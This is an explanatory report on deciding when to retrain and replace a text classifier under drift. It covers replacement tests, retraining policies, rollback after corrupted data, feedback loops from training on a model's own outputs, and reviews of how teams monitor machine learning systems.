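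A new model must also show some evidence that it is better before it replaces the old one. This test ignores texts that both models get right or both get wrong. If the new model alone is right on *a* texts and the old model alone on *b*, the test statistic is

*z* = (*a* − *b*) / √(*a* + *b*).

If the supplier compares two versions on 300 labelled messages, and only the new version is right on 20 of them while only the old version is right on 10, *z* is 1.8. The framework requires a *z* of at least 1, which is a weak standard because an update that is no more accurate than the old version would meet it about 16% of the time.

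This procedure sometimes did worse than simpler policies, although Sadeghian and colleagues had expected it to do at least as well everywhere. They tested it on 13 streams and scored each policy by its correct predictions minus a penalty for its actions. When retraining lowered the score by as much as a single error, one of two simple policies, retraining at fixed intervals or retraining whenever the detector fired, scored best on every stream. On 11 of the 13, the framework did better without the trial stage, because the trial rejected too many useful updates.

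The framework did better when each retrain was counted as equivalent to many errors. On four streams, it beat both retraining policies and doing nothing when that number was between about 240 and 960. A text project could well be in this range. If labeling 2,000 new messages takes 40 hours and each error takes up five minutes of staff time, a retrain is equivalent to 480 errors. But a policy that compared the expected benefit of each retrain with its equivalent in errors was also competitive. When a retrain was counted as 100 errors, the framework beat that policy on only five of the 13 streams.

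The streams contain no text, only records of things like electricity prices, flight delays and insects passing a sensor, and the correct answers arrive automatically after a short delay. With its standard settings, the framework needs about 6,400 items to go from the onset of drift to full adoption of a new model. The supplier would need nearly four months to receive that many messages, and would have to pay people to label a large share of them. For a small project, the framework's order of steps is more useful than its settings.

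### Retraining on corrupted data or the model's own outputs

Retraining can make a classifier worse if the new data are faulty. Suppose an update to the supplier's export cuts off every message after 200 characters, but staff label the messages in the customer system, where they can read the full text. The training set will then contain polite opening sentences labelled as urgent because of a gas leak mentioned further down. A classifier trained on them will learn to associate the wrong words with urgency, and will still do so after engineers repair the export.

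Sadeghian and colleagues tested whether rollback protects against retraining on corrupted data. They corrupted a stream of flight data subtly enough that their input checks caught only 0.5% of it. In 22 of 30 runs, the framework rolled back new models after the corruption began, but only about 56% of its predictions were correct, against 61% for ordinary retraining. They attribute this to the framework's smaller training sets and a type of model that suited the flight data poorly. The safeguard therefore did more harm than good in this experiment, but that doesn't show that retraining on corrupted data is safe. Simple input checks are still worthwhile, and the same framework's input filter caught 99.9% of a cruder corruption. For text, a team can track the share of empty messages, the distribution of lengths and the number of exact duplicates.

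Training a classifier on its own outputs is also dangerous. Suppose the supplier's staff correct wrongly flagged messages but never read the unflagged ones, and the next version trains on the result. If recall is 80%, a fifth of the urgent messages enter the training set labelled "not urgent". In the worst case, each new version finds 80% of the messages labelled urgent and none of the mislabelled ones, so recall falls to 64% after one round and 51% after two. Real classifiers may do better, since they can learn the right pattern despite some wrong labels. Detecting the decline would require a random audit of unflagged messages, because a test split labelled in the same way would count the missed messages as correct.

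### What teams track

Two reviews compare scholarly publications with practitioner sources such as tool websites, blogs and documentation. One of them, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), covered 136 sources and left out large language models. Practitioner sources gave declining model performance as a reason for monitoring about twice as often as scholarly ones (28% to 13%), and a shortage of labels almost three times as often (8% to 3%). Scholarly work put more weight on safety, partly because much of it concerns robots and vehicles. The review also found that scholarly work often assumes labels are available. Changes in the input data made up 26% of the monitoring targets in practitioner sources, compared with 18% in scholarly ones.

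Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) limited a second review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, to systems in real use and included language models. Its 94 sources most often covered monitoring of operational measures (such as speed and cost), changes in the inputs, safety, and changes in the predictions. Only two covered monitoring of concept shift as such. This probably understates the attention it gets, because the review counted accuracy checks separately, and those can reveal concept shift when they use new labels. But fifteen sources reported that correct labels arrive late or never, or are lost because someone acted on the prediction. Eight offered a way around the problem, mostly substitute measures.

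The tools largely automate detection and alerts, but people still do most of the work of finding the cause of a problem. Finding the cause was the most frequently reported difficulty (31 sources), followed by unclear responsibilities and missing skills (30).

These counts describe what publications and vendors write about, which may differ from what teams do. A tool's website can list drift detection as a feature even if few customers turn it on. The evidence that the tools work is also limited. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that present a method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, and 42 of those are practitioner sources. Only nine report testing their monitoring on a live system.
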